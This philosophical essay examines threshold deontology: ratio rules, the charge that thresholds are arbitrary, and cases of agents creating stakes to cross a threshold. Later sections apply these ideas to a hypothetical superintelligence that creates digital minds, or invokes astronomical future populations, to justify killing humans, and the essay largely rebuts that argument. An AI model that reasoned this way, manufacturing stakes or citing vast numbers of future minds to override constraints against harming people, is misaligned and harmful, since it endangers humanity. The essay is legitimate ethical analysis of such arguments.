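The least-infringement rule applies the constraint again to every further killing, which seems closest to what Cook and Johnson wanted from a constraint that remains in force after being overridden. Its weakness is that it needs a point at which the catastrophe ends. If killing one person would still leave 1,001 people to die, Janik would face another catastrophe and might have to kill more people, whereas he would have to stop if it left 999.

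A ratio rule needs something similar. Suppose Janik can kill one person to save 5,000, or four to save 5,100. Killing four saves 1,275 people for each person killed, which meets a required ratio of 1,000 to one. But the three extra killings save only 100 more people, so on their own they fall far short. To rule them out, he has to apply the ratio to each additional killing as well as to the whole plan. In their analysis of counter-terrorism, Zamir and Medina likewise consider an act's marginal net benefit and the alternatives to it.

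### Why a steeper rule does not set a limit

All five rules have the form B ≥ f(H), where f gives a finite requirement for any finite harm. A large enough benefit therefore always meets the requirement, however steeply f rises. Under the squared rule, justifying the killing of a million people would require a benefit of a thousand trillion lives, which is more than 100,000 times the number of humans now alive. A steeper rule could require a number too long to write down. These requirements might forbid every killing anyone will ever have the chance to consider, but only because the available benefits happen to be too small.

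A threshold deontologist who wants a firmer guarantee could hold that some harms can never be justified. For instance, she might allow killing one person to save enough others but hold that nobody may ever kill more than a million. This would make her a moderate about some killings and an absolutist about the rest. She would have to explain why the millionth killing can be justified but the next one cannot.

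Alternatively, she could restrict what counts as a benefit. The Stanford encyclopedia attributes to Alexander the view that good consequences achieved by using someone without consent do not count at all in deciding whether an act is permissible. B is then zero for any killing of this kind, so the restriction amounts to an absolute prohibition.

A milder approach would let each additional life count for less. If the first 1,000 lives counted in full, the next 1,000 counted half as much, and so on, B could never reach 2,000, however many people were in danger. So under a ratio of 1,000, no benefit would justify killing ten people. But past the first few thousand, the lives of people about to die would count for almost nothing, merely because so many others were also in danger.

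Excluding whole kinds of benefit avoids that result, but it protects people only from being harmed for the sake of those kinds. If a rule excludes headaches and money but still counts lives, enough lives will meet any finite threshold.

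## Where to put the threshold, and the charge of arbitrariness

If enough lives can meet any finite threshold, much depends on where the threshold lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes justifying its location as the main theoretical difficulty for threshold deontology. If torturing an innocent person becomes permissible once 1,000 lives are at stake, why not 900, or 2,000?

Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, set out the objection with a series of cases. Terrorists have taken hostages and will kill them unless you murder an innocent person. In Act 1 the murder saves one hostage, in Act 2 it saves two, and so on up to Act 400, in which it saves everyone on a hijacked plane. A threshold deontologist presumably thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is permissible. Ellis thought she also seems committed to four claims:

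1. There is some number of lives at which the murder stops being wrong.
2. Any way of specifying that number is arbitrary.
3. That number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

These claims cannot all be true. Ellis considered the third undeniable, so a threshold deontologist has to give up one of the others or accept a contradiction.

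People who ask "why 1,000?" may be objecting that nobody knows the number, that there is no exact number to know, or that nothing explains why the number is what it is. Threshold deontologists have sensible replies to the first two objections. Ellis and Alexander mainly wanted an explanation, which is much harder to give.

### Ignorance and vagueness

A threshold could exist even if we don't know where it is. An engineer may not know what load will bring down a bridge, but there is such a load, and she knows what sort of facts determine it, such as the strength of the steel. Ellis doubted that any facts determine a moral threshold in this way. He thought that people who believe a foetus becomes a person at a precise moment, perhaps because God makes it one, are mistaken, but he could see what they believe we are ignorant of. If the murder becomes permissible at Act 27, it is hard to imagine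 what we could learn that would explain the difference from Act 26, since we already know how many people the murder saves in each.

Ellis was harsher about the suggestion that a wise person can settle the matter by judgement, calling it "little more than bluff and rhetoric". He argued that some considerations must bear on her verdict, even if she can't explain it, and that telling her to weigh the murder against the deaths only restates the problem.

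The usual reply to the complaint that there is no exact number is that the threshold is vague. Adding grains of sand can eventually make a heap, but no single grain makes the difference. Murdering one person might likewise become less and less wrong as the number of people saved goes up, with no exact point at which it becomes permissible. Ellis noticed that this change can be gradual even though lives come in whole numbers, because other goods can fill the gaps. For example, saving 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel falls between saving 56 people and saving 57.

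Nozick pictured the transition as abrupt, like the sudden changes that mathematicians study in catastrophe theory. A threshold deontologist can instead hold that it is gradual, and then she does not have to explain why 1,000 lives are enough when 999 are not.

She still has to explain why the blurred region lies around 1,000 and not around ten or a million. Ellis compared this problem to drawing a line between red and orange. Any exact line would be arbitrary, but it would have to fall between the shades people agree are clearly red and those they agree are clearly orange. He thought agreement could not play that role in ethics, because a person must be able to ask whether everyone around her is wrong. If everybody settled on fifty lives and nobody could say why, he would find this "an utterly bizarre mystery".

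### Whether constraints and consequences can be weighed

Ellis traced the problem to a difference between two kinds of moral consideration. Deontologists hold that murder is wrong in itself, whatever it leads to, while the reason to prevent deaths is that doing so brings about a better outcome. Ellis thought it plausible that two such considerations are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be weighed on a common scale. If so, an agent might have no way to rank the two demands, or, as absolutists believe, no amount of good might ever outweigh the constraint against murder. A threshold deontologist has to reject both possibilities.

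Speed limits do not raise this difficulty. Someone who speeds along an empty road to get a heart-attack patient to hospital breaks a rule that exists to protect life in order to protect life. People may disagree about when that is justified, but they know what sort of considerations are relevant.

Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, defended thresholds against Alexander's charge that they are ad hoc, added by deontologists only to escape counterexamples. On his view, the most stringent obligation always prevails. Leona's obligation not to kill her patient is more stringent than any obligation to save the other five, but when millions of lives are at stake, the obligation to save them is more stringent. The threshold is the point at which the opposing obligations are equally stringent, so the same principle applies on both sides of it.

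This makes the threshold look much less like an afterthought, though it does not yet show where the threshold lies. Moore recognized that stringency must be explained independently of which obligation prevails. Otherwise, his principle is trivially true, and we still don't know why one killing should balance 1,000 deaths rather than ten.

But Ellis was too quick to infer that considerations that differ in kind are incommensurable. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch and you pass a stranger bleeding at the roadside. Deontologists think that breaking a promise is also wrong for reasons beyond its results. Yet almost everyone agrees that you should stop and help, and that you should keep the promise if the stranger is only bored. Neither judgement would make sense if the two kinds of consideration could not be weighed against each other. Ellis could accept that neither makes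 sense, but then his argument would count against almost any morality that recognizes more than one kind of duty.

Ellis still saw some merit in the middle ground. He thought that absolutism and consequentialism are both hard to believe, and that people may be more certain that the truth lies somewhere between them than they are of either theory. Anyone who trusts that conviction has some reason to reject both a threshold of two lives and a constraint that no number could override, though the range between them is enormous.

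Ellis's own solution was to give up the idea that acts are wrong in themselves and to model moral requirements on the law. If hostage cases became common, legislators might write an exception into the law against murder, and they would have to choose a number. They could use the law's aims to find a rough range and choose arbitrarily within it, as they do with many other legal limits. Ellis admitted that this was only the hint of a theory. It would explain the number, but with a serious drawback, because the constraint would then depend on the aims of a system of rules rather than on what the murderer does to the victim.

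*Moral Puzzles and Legal Perplexities* (Hurd 2018) collects chapters on Alexander's work, including Moore's and Richard Arneson's *Deontology's Travails*. Cole (2018) gives threshold deontology "two cheers" in *Real-World Criminal Law and the Norm Against Punishing the Innocent*. Criminal law is a useful test of the charge of arbitrariness. Any court that convicts people will sometimes punish an innocent person by mistake, so a legal system has to decide how much proof to require. Nobody can derive the exact amount, but few people conclude that all convictions are illegitimate. The comparison is limited because a court that makes a mistake does not knowingly punish an innocent person, whereas Janik knows that the bystander is innocent.

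### Asking people where the threshold lies

Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, agreed with Ellis that constraints and consequences are incommensurable but denied that this makes thresholds arbitrary. He argued that threshold deontology is meant to systematize commonsense morality, so we can use people's considered judgements to locate the thresholds. He also replaced the exact threshold with a range. In Ellis's series, for example, the murder might be forbidden before Act 50, permitted but not required from Act 50 to Act 100, and required after that. The range begins where people, on average, become unsure what to do, and ends where they become sure the murder is required.

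Alexander had already objected to relying on intuitions in this way. Even if almost everyone accepted a threshold of 56 lives, he would want "some deeper explanation" of why their intuition should decide the matter. Cook replied that the theory takes commonsense intuitions for granted and needs nothing deeper. That may be enough for someone who only wants to describe what people believe, but it gives a bystander no reason why he may be killed to save 1,000 people and not to save 100, except that most people share that intuition.

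Cook would look for thresholds separately in each culture, and he doubted that one culture could be closer to the truth than another. He had no detailed method for collecting people's judgements, and the choice of method can change the threshold greatly. Suppose ten people were asked how many lives must be at stake before someone may kill one innocent person, and they answered 5, 10, 20, 50, 50, 100, 1,000, 1,000, 10,000 and one million. The median answer would be 75, but the mean would be about 101,000. The geometric mean, which is less affected by a few huge answers, would be about 275.

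If an absolutist joins the group and answers "never", the median rises to 100 and the mean no longer exists. Cook would set aside the intuitions of absolutists and consequentialists because he considers them contrary to common sense. But deciding in advance whose judgements count as common sense partly determines the threshold.

Several experiments bear on Cook's proposal. In 2006 the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon reported that people distinguish between whether an act breaks a moral rule and whether it is wrong all things considered, which fits the idea that an infringement need not be a violation. In 2014 the psychologists Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon found that people more readily accepted killing one person when it would save a very large number, such as 500. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues published a study of how 70,000 people in 42 countries responded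 to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. People in every country ranked the three sacrifices in the same order of acceptability, but the proportion who accepted each one varied substantially between countries.

These findings suggest that numbers matter to ordinary moral judgement, but they do not locate a threshold. Suppose that 30 per cent of people would permit a killing that saved ten lives, 60 per cent one that saved 1,000, and 90 per cent one that saved a million. This could be because each person grows gradually more confident as the number rises, as the appeal to vagueness would predict, or because each person has a sharp threshold and those thresholds differ. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask the same people about many numbers, and their earlier answers might influence their later ones. She would also have to ask separately whether the killing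 is permitted and whether it is required, since Cook's range has a boundary for each. Even if everyone gave the same answers, Alexander could still ask why those answers were correct.

### One life short

Agreeing on a number would not prevent some very odd behaviour near it. Alexander assumed, for the sake of argument, that torturing one innocent person is permissible only if at least 100 lives are at stake. A terrorist has hidden a bomb with 99 hostages, and the police believe that torturing his innocent mother will make him reveal where they are. Because 99 lives are too few, the police trick a man in a wheelchair into moving closer to the bomb. He was already near enough to risk injury, but not death. Now the blast will kill him because he cannot get away in time. With 100 lives at stake, the police torture the mother, and the terrorist reveals where the bomb is.

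The man in the wheelchair may even be better off, since the bomb no longer threatens to injure him. The mother suffers, though she has done nothing to lose her protection. The police removed it by putting someone else in danger. Alexander added that the man might have agreed to move if asked, because he would expect the police to rescue him. Alexander said that threshold deontologists should not let people create a threshold crossing voluntarily. Otherwise, a crowd could make torture permissible just by walking into danger.

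Vagueness offers little protection against this. If no single extra person can carry the police across a blurred threshold, they could lure a hundred.

Cook replied that it was wrong to lure the man, because the police used him as a means to using someone else. He also argued that the luring did not save 100 lives, since without it 99 people would have died and the man would probably have been injured. This seems right, but Cook still accepted that the police may torture the mother once the man is in danger. It would be strange to tell her that they may torture her only because they have already wronged somebody else.

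It may be better to assess the luring and the torture together. Compared with doing nothing, the whole plan saves 99 people from death and one from a probable injury. This falls short of 100 lives, so the police are not permitted to carry it out. The mother then keeps the protection she had before they approached the man, provided that the police are responsible for both steps. If he had moved closer by accident, the threshold would be met and she would lose that protection.

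In another of Alexander's cases, the terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places, each with its own bomb. The police begin to torture his mother, and he reveals one location. Only 99 people are now in danger. If the police therefore have to stop, they will have tortured her to save one person, which could never have justified it. Cook thought they should continue, because the torture is a single process that will save all 100. He also accepted that if the terrorist stopped talking after fifty rescues, the torture would have been impermissible from the start. On this view, whether the police may begin depends on something they may have no way of knowing.

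A third case involves the terrorist's innocent brother and sister. The police aren't sure that torturing one of them will be enough, so they torture both, although saving 100 lives can justify torturing only one person. If torturing either sibling alone would have worked, which of them did the police wrong? Cook answered that the wrong is impersonal and is done to neither sibling. This removes the puzzle but is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks, as Johnson does, that constraints express respect for particular people.

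### Repeated infringements

Whether we judge acts separately or together matters even more when an agent infringes a constraint many times. Suppose one may kill an innocent person only to save at least 1,000 others, and a village of 1,000 people faces one unrelated disaster after another. Each time, an agent can save the whole village only by killing one outsider. Every killing meets the threshold, but after 1,000 disasters she has killed 1,000 people to keep 1,000 alive. No one who accepted such a high threshold would approve the killings as a single plan.

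Even a ratio threshold permits each killing here but forbids the whole plan, because the same villagers count as a benefit again with every rescue.

If the agent can see the disasters coming, she can treat her response to all of them as one plan and refuse to start. If each disaster is a surprise, her earlier victims are already dead, and the villagers need rescuing just as much as they did the first time. If she raises the threshold each time she kills someone, she might have to let the whole village die because of killings that were permissible at the time, while a newcomer who has killed no one may still kill the next outsider to save it.

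### Stakes that an agent has created

Alexander's police example is troubling when applied to an agent that can create minds. Suppose that a superintelligence may kill a human only if a million lives are at stake, and that none are now. It then creates a million digital minds on hardware that will soon fail, and the only way to repair the hardware would kill a human. Assume for now that each digital mind counts as much as a human, though whether such minds would count towards a threshold is a further question.

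The police had to find a person they could put in danger, but the superintelligence needs only enough computing power to create minds. If it may count stakes it has produced itself, it can get around any constraint with a finite threshold whenever it can create enough minds, and raising the threshold would only require it to create more.

The simplest version of this fails if we assess the plan as a whole. If the superintelligence had done nothing, no digital minds would have been in danger, so its plan saves nobody. The plan could meet the threshold only if creating the minds counted as a benefit in itself.

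The case is harder if the superintelligence created the minds in good faith and discovered the fault in the hardware later. The minds are not to blame, and it would be unfair to treat their lives as less important because of who put them in danger. Someone who carelessly sets a building on fire cannot say that the people trapped inside matter less because he started the fire. If anything, he has a stronger duty to rescue them. But we would expect him to bear the burdens of the rescue himself before he imposed any on a stranger.

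A threshold deontologist could build this into her theory. Lives that an agent has endangered would count in full when the agent decides what to give up for them, but not when it decides whether to harm someone else. The superintelligence might then have to let the minds die where an agent that had no part in creating them would be permitted to kill the human to save them. It could try to exploit this difference by creating the minds and leaving the decision to a successor.

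She could instead forbid agents to create minds that they can foresee having to save by harming someone else. This would treat the earlier act as the wrong, as Cook did when he condemned the police for luring the man towards the bomb. But if a superintelligence broke the rule and created the minds anyway, she would still have to decide whether it could kill the human to save them.

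## The argument that astronomical stakes cross any threshold

A superintelligence might not need to put anyone in danger to raise the stakes, because the universe may have room for far more minds than any proposed threshold requires. If it could fill that room only by harming humans, someone could defend the harm as follows:

1. Every constraint, including the one against killing humans, gives way at some finite level of stakes.
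2. A superintelligence could create or protect vastly more minds than there are humans.
3. The good of those minds counts towards the level at which the constraint gives way.
4. Their good adds up, so enough of them will reach that level.
5. Harming humans is necessary to secure this good.
6. So it would be permissible for the superintelligence to harm humans.

Absolutists reject premise 1, as does a threshold deontologist who would let Janik kill the bystander but thinks nobody may ever kill more than a million people. The philosopher David Thorstad's doubts about how large the future is likely to be bear on premise 2. Premise 3 is false if digital minds have no moral status, meaning that their interests do not count in themselves. Many of these minds would also be possible people, who would exist only if the superintelligence created them, and some philosophers think there is little or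 no reason to create happy lives. Premise 4 is in doubt if limited aggregation is correct, because small benefits then cannot add up to outweigh a great loss. Premise 5 is false if the superintelligence could leave humans alone and still secure nearly all of the good.

The argument's conclusion is only that the harm is permissible. Someone who thinks the superintelligence is obligated to harm humans also has to claim that agents have a duty to secure so great a good. The philosopher Charlotte Unruh denies that there is any general duty of this kind.

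### How many minds there could be

The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10 trillion (10¹³) stars. If each star could sustain 10 billion (10¹⁰) biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10²³ of them at a time. Bostrom offered this as his most conservative figure, since it assumes that nobody ever makes a digital mind.

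For simulated people, he relied on estimates that a planet-sized computer using the energy of one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. One star could therefore power 10²⁵ minds, and 10¹³ stars could power 10³⁸. If each simulated life lasts about 100 years, there would be 10³⁸ lives a century. The figure depends on nanotechnology that no one has built and on the assumption that a computer carrying out a brain's operations would have experiences like ours.

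Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, extended the calculation to every star that probes from Earth could reach before the expansion of the universe puts it out of range. Probes travelling at close to the speed of light could reach roughly 10²⁰ stars. If one star in ten has a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years, about 10³⁵ biological humans could live. For simulated people, he imagined solar collectors around the stars powering extremely efficient computers. *Superintelligence 8*, an online guide to this part of the book, puts the total at 10⁸⁵ or more operations, enough for 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives at roughly 10²⁷ operations each. Bostrom thought the true number was probably larger, but he assumed there are no extraterrestrial civilizations.

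Much smaller futures would still contain a great many people. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that our effect on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. They cite estimates by Toby Newberry, the lowest of which is 10¹⁴ future people, based on 10¹⁰ people a century living on Earth for a million years. Allowing for digital minds on Earth raises this to 10¹⁸. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a digital population could grow very quickly, since anyone with enough hardware can copy a digital mind exactly, whereas human populations take generations to grow.

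| Estimate | Lives | Lives per human now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Biological humans on Earth for a million years | 10¹⁴ | 12,500 |
| The same period on Earth, with digital minds | 10¹⁸ | about 10⁸ |
| Biological humans in the supercluster at one time | 10²³ | about 10¹³ |
| Simulated lives in the supercluster in one century | 10³⁸ | about 10²⁸ |
| Simulated lives in the reachable universe, in total | 10⁵⁸ | about 10⁴⁸ |

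### What the thresholds require

At a ratio of 1,000 to one, killing all eight billion humans would require 8 × 10¹² lives, or eight trillion. Every estimate in the table is higher than that, even the one with no digital minds and no space travel. (That estimate could hardly justify killing humanity, since the 10¹⁴ people would be our own descendants.)

A steeper rule does little to keep astronomical stakes from crossing the threshold. For the killing of eight billion people, the squared rule, B ≥ kH², requires 6.4 × 10²² lives, still fewer than the biological humans who could live in the supercluster at one time. Cubing the harm would raise the requirement to about 5 × 10³², fewer than the simulated lives in a single century. For the requirement to exceed 10⁵⁸ lives, the threshold would have to rise with the sixth power of the harm.

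A threshold deontologist could adopt such a rule without denying premise 1, since the threshold would still be finite. But a sixth-power rule would have odd results in ordinary catastrophes. Killing ten people would be permissible only to save at least a billion, so if ten bystanders stood between Janik and the detonator, he would have to let everyone from Washington to Boston die. There also seems to be little reason to choose the sixth power except to avoid this argument, which is the kind of ad hoc manoeuvre that Alexander complained about.

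### Whether the future is likely to be so large

Bostrom's figures are for what could exist, and the number of lives we should expect may be far smaller. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, showed how much depends on the risk of extinction. In his simplest model, each century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving the next century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the next two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the value of all future centuries, weighted by the chance of reaching them, gives

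V = v(1 − r)/r.

Some people who worry about extinction put the risk this century at around 20 per cent. If the risk stays at that level every century, the expected future is worth only four centuries like this one. If the risk is 0.1 per cent per century, the expected future is worth nearly a thousand.

The difference matters for a ratio threshold. If each century contains 10¹⁰ lives and the risk is 20 per cent per century, the expected future contains 4 × 10¹⁰ lives, or five for each human now alive, which is far below 1,000. To reach eight trillion lives, the risk would have to fall to about one in 800 per century. Thorstad also considered futures whose value grows over time. If the value of each century rises with the square of the number of centuries from now, a 20 per cent risk makes the future worth 180 centuries like this one, or fewer than two trillion lives, which is still too few.

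These results depend on the risk staying high forever. Many people who think the risk is high now also accept what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad thinks the evidence for this is poor, but even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the risk soon settles at one in a million per century adds about 1,000 centuries to the expected future, which is enough to pass eight trillion lives. Greaves and MacAskill similarly argue that even a 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds at least 10³² lives to the expected number.

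Thorstad raises a different difficulty in *The scope of longtermism*: an effect's probability may fall faster than its size grows. If each tenfold increase in the size of an effect makes it a hundred times less likely, the largest effects add almost nothing to the expected total. He thinks most of our acts are like this, because few make a large and lasting difference to the far future, though he allows that the search for dangerous asteroids may be an exception. He also notes that many of the most persuasive arguments for a duty to help the far future assume enormous stakes, and that expected benefits are less able to override other duties as they shrink.

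These are strong reasons to distrust anyone today who would harm people for the sake of 10⁵⁸ lives. They would be weaker reasons to distrust a superintelligence that had already settled thousands of stars. It would know much more about what it could achieve, and a civilization spread that widely would be hard to destroy in a single catastrophe.

### What sparing humanity would cost

The huge totals also overstate the benefit of killing everyone, which is only the difference between the future a superintelligence could build without humans and the future it could build around them. A superintelligence might be able to create 10³⁸ minds, but it would not lose all of them by leaving humans alone.

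If the superintelligence lets humans keep the Sun and everything that orbits it, which is far more than they need, it still has all but one of the supercluster's 10¹³ stars. If all future minds are biological, Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁰ people per star means the Sun would support about as many people as it does now. Killing eight billion people would make room for ten billion others, or 1.25 for each person killed, and no serious threshold for killing is that low.

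Counting future generations does not change the result, because the humans who were replaced would also have had descendants. According to a United Nations projection that Greaves and MacAskill cite, the human population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100 anyway, so the superintelligence would gain nothing by clearing the solar system for other biological people.

The answer changes if the minds are simulated. One star could run about 10²⁵ of them, so leaving the Sun to humans would mean giving up more than 10¹⁵ minds for each human spared. That is about a trillion times a threshold ratio of 1,000, and it includes only minds that could run at the same time.

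Humans could manage with much less than a star. Greaves and MacAskill note that the solar system offers over two billion times as much sunlight as we have access to now. If humans kept only the sunlight that reaches Earth, the superintelligence would give up about 5 × 10¹⁵ minds, or 625,000 per human, which still exceeds the threshold. For it to give up fewer than eight trillion minds, humans would have to live on about a six-hundredth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, much less than falls on the world's farmland.

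So on these figures premise 5 holds only if simulated minds count. If they do, a ratio threshold would permit a superintelligence that had already filled ten trillion stars to kill everyone on Earth in order to fill one more. This is very hard to accept, and it suggests that something besides the ratio matters. Janik prevents a catastrophe, but having one less star for digital minds is not a catastrophe in any ordinary sense. A threshold deontologist who follows Moore in emphasizing the prevention of horrible consequences could therefore refuse to count the loss.

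She could also argue that the value of a future has an upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay by the research organisation Forethought, illustrates this with a formula in which value always rises with everyone's total wellbeing but levels off below a maximum. The essay also describes a future in which a hundred billion happy people at a time live in peace on a restored Earth or beyond it. Common sense suggests that this already has a large fraction of the value of the best possible future. If so, adding 10²⁵ minds to a universe that already has 10³⁸ would barely improve it. On the same view, the deaths of eight billion people would also make almost no difference to the value of the universe. Killing them would still violate the constraint, because it protects each of them and the harm to them does not shrink when other minds are flourishing elsewhere.

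The upper limit would not protect humans in every case. For example, if the superintelligence could use only the Sun's resources, sparing humanity could mean giving up a large part of all the value it could ever create. Its choice would also be harder if humans stood to lose only some of their resources. Shulman and Bostrom warn that digital minds might have stronger claims than humans to land, energy or state aid, so human interests could suffer even if nobody broke a constraint.

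### Greaves and MacAskill's principle

One might expect Greaves and MacAskill to accept the argument for harming humans, since they think that the far future matters more than almost anything else we can affect. Most of their paper is axiological, which means that it concerns which outcomes are better. To reach a deontic conclusion, about what people ought to do, they use a principle about high stakes. It implies that one ought to choose a near-best option when three conditions hold:

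- the axiological stakes are very high, meaning that the outcomes of the available options differ greatly in value;
- there are no serious side-constraints, such as a prohibition on torture, that stand in the way;
- the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, as they might be when the agent would have to give up only luxuries.

They apply the principle to decisions about spending money and choosing a career. Someone who gives to pandemic prevention instead of malaria nets does not have to kill or torture anybody. Wilkinson (2023) agrees in *How to neglect the long term* that such decisions do not conflict with ordinary constraints.

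The principle therefore does not permit a superintelligence to kill humans, because the constraint against killing is as serious as any and so does not meet the second condition. Greaves and MacAskill even allow that some acts may be wrong however much is at stake, so an absolutist can accept the whole principle. Premise 1 of the argument for harming humans is a much stronger claim, because it implies that high enough stakes can override any constraint.

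Without the exemption, the principle would still not require the superintelligence to kill anyone if it can leave humans the Sun. Greaves and MacAskill measure "near-best" as a proportion of the greatest available benefit, giving 90 per cent as an example. Sparing humanity would secure all but a ten-trillionth of that benefit, so it would easily count as near-best.

They discuss atrocities in a footnote, using the French Revolution as their example. They think the guillotine would not be justified even if the Revolution made the world more liberal and democratic in the long run, partly because absolutism, or something close to it, is much more plausible for constraints this serious. They add that in almost all cases some other option would do a similar amount of long-term good without breaking the constraint, and that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

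An earlier version of the principle, from 2019, was much closer to premise 1. According to this version, when the stakes are high, constraints and prerogatives tend to be insignificant in comparison. Mogensen criticized it in *Staking Our Future*, partly because enough trivial benefits could add up to high stakes.

### Whether anyone has a duty to do the most good

Unruh thinks that even the later version is too demanding. In *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, she argues that deontologists can deny that anyone has a general duty to bring about the best outcome, even when doing so would violate no constraint. On her view, the duty to help others is inherently limited. People should help often enough, but they have considerable freedom to decide whom to help and how. Devoting one's life to a local school isn't wrong merely because working to prevent pandemics would have done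 more good.

Unruh draws on the philosopher David Wiggins, who held that beneficence is personal. A kind person rescues someone or supports a cause because that person or cause matters, not simply to increase the amount of good in the world. Greaves and MacAskill's principle, by contrast, seems to start from a duty to do as much good as possible, with exceptions for constraints and prerogatives.

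Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to utilitarianism, replied that people can care about both individuals and numbers. Someone who cares about each of a hundred strangers has a reason to save all of them instead of one. He also found it hard to believe that the freedom Unruh describes extends to help that requires no sacrifice. Suppose a person is drowning and your finger is resting on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. It would be indecent to refuse to press it on the grounds that your chosen cause is music and the rescue would not advance it.

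Chappell then added a second button, which would support the arts, and only the first button pressed would work. Some people may think you are free to choose the arts over one stranger's life, but if the lifesaving button would prevent a genocide, choosing the arts would again be indecent. Chappell concluded that the freedom to favour one's own projects depends on the stakes, just as threshold deontologists think constraints do. He also argued that a good person wants to do more than duty requires, so we can have decisive reasons to do what is best even if nobody calls it a duty.

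Chappell's examples are convincing, and it is hard to see why anyone would need the freedom to let a person drown when saving them would require no sacrifice. Unruh's view is more plausible when helping would take over someone's life. But none of these cases involves harming anyone, so even if Chappell is right about all of them, it does not follow that a superintelligence may kill humans to help others.

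Unruh's objection also fails to defeat the argument for harming humans, because that argument concludes only that the harm is permissible. A reason can be strong enough to justify an act without being the kind that makes it a duty. Perhaps creating 10²⁵ minds is good enough to justify the harm it requires, even though nobody is obliged to create them. To block this, Unruh would have to hold that larger numbers do not make the justification stronger. She suggests that the strength of our reasons to help may depend on our commitments and relationships "in addition to or instead of" the number of interests at stake. Premise 4 is false if the strength depends on these instead of numbers, but if it depends on both, a large enough population could still meet the threshold.

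Wiggins answered more directly that we have no reason of beneficence at all to commit an atrocity, so the good it would do never counts in its favor. This would protect humans from a superintelligence, however many minds it could create. But if the same reasoning applied to every killing of an innocent person, it would also forbid Janik to kill the bystander. A threshold deontologist would have to explain why the good Janik does counts when the superintelligence's does not.

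## Whether small benefits and small chances add up across people

In Janik's case, killing one person is guaranteed to save millions of lives. A superintelligence might offer each beneficiary much less, such as a little extra happiness or a tiny chance of a long life. Premise 4 of the argument from astronomical stakes implies that enough goods like these would meet any threshold. Many deontologists think that some of these goods could never meet it, no matter how many people received them.

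### Jones and the World Cup

In a standard example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones is trapped under electrical equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting painful shocks. Nobody can free him without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think we should rescue Jones straight away, however many viewers miss the match.

Mogensen used the case against the 2019 version of Greaves and MacAskill's principle about high stakes. If watching the match is worth something to each viewer and these values add up, a large enough audience has more to lose than Jones. Adding viewers could make the total as large as we liked, and we would still have to save him. High stakes therefore don't always settle what we ought to do. Mogensen pointed out that he needed only the weaker claim that we are always permitted to save Jones.

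The case matters even more for constraints against harming people, because if no number of viewers could justify leaving Jones to suffer, it is hard to see how any number could justify giving him the shocks.

One might object that the outcome in which Jones goes free is better, because relieving severe pain is worth more than any amount of football. The stakes would then favour Jones, and the case would not be a counterexample. Mogensen answered with a spectrum argument, which the philosophers Alastair Norcross and Larry Temkin had developed. It seems better to relieve a thousand people of a pain slightly milder than Jones's than to relieve Jones. It seems better still to relieve a million people of a slightly milder pain than that, and so on, until the pain is no worse than the annoyance of missing a match. If "better than" is transitive (whenever A is better than B and B is better than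 C, A is better than C), then sparing enough viewers this annoyance is better than freeing Jones.

The same steps seem to show that we ought to leave him there. At each stage, surely, we ought to help the larger group. Mogensen replied that "ought to do A rather than B" is not transitive, citing a case that Johann Frick based on the work of Frances Kamm. A train is heading towards five people. You can:

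- let it kill the five;
- divert it towards one person, whom it will kill;
- push that person in front of it, which will stop the train but leave her with a life barely worth living.

You ought to divert the train, killing one woman, rather than let it kill the five. You also ought to let it kill the five rather than save them by pushing her, which would injure her but not kill her. If "ought" were transitive, it would follow that you ought to divert the train rather than push her. But the five survive either way, and she is better off injured than dead, so it would be strange to insist on killing her.

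This shows that a chain of "ought" judgements can break, but not that the chain from Jones to the viewers does. The judgements about the train depend on how the harm comes about, whereas every step in the spectrum is the same kind of choice, between relieving a worse pain for fewer people and a milder one for more. Anyone who thinks we should save Jones still has to explain what goes wrong in the chain.

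### Limited aggregation

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defended a principle that could explain it. He began with two common judgements: we ought to save a large number of people from being bedridden for life rather than save one person from death, but we ought to save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm.

Under Voorhoeve's principle of limited aggregation, Aggregate Relevant Claims, we add up the claims on each side but count a claim only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim against it. He based the comparison on which of their own interests people may put ahead of a stranger's. Nobody may save her own finger instead of a stranger's life, so a claim to keep a finger is irrelevant when someone else's life is at stake.

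On this view, neighbouring pains on the spectrum are always relevant to each other, so at each step we ought to help the larger group. Jones's pain and the viewers' annoyance are too far apart to compare, so when those are the only two claims, we ought to save Jones.

Joe Horton has argued that all such views face a fatal dilemma. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* sets out this argument and disputes it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a claim to avoid death has a strength of 100, a claim to keep a hand 20, and a claim to avoid a broken finger 2. A claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the claim we compare it with. You can either spare 150 people a broken finger, for a total of 300, or save 13 people's hands, for a total of 260, so you should spare the fingers.

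Now suppose the first group gains two dying people and the second gains one person who will lose a hand. On a view that compares every claim with the strongest claim on either side, the fingers no longer count, because they are too minor compared with death. The first group's total falls to 200 and the second group's rises to 280, so you should now save the hands, even though the first group gained more claims than the second, and stronger ones.

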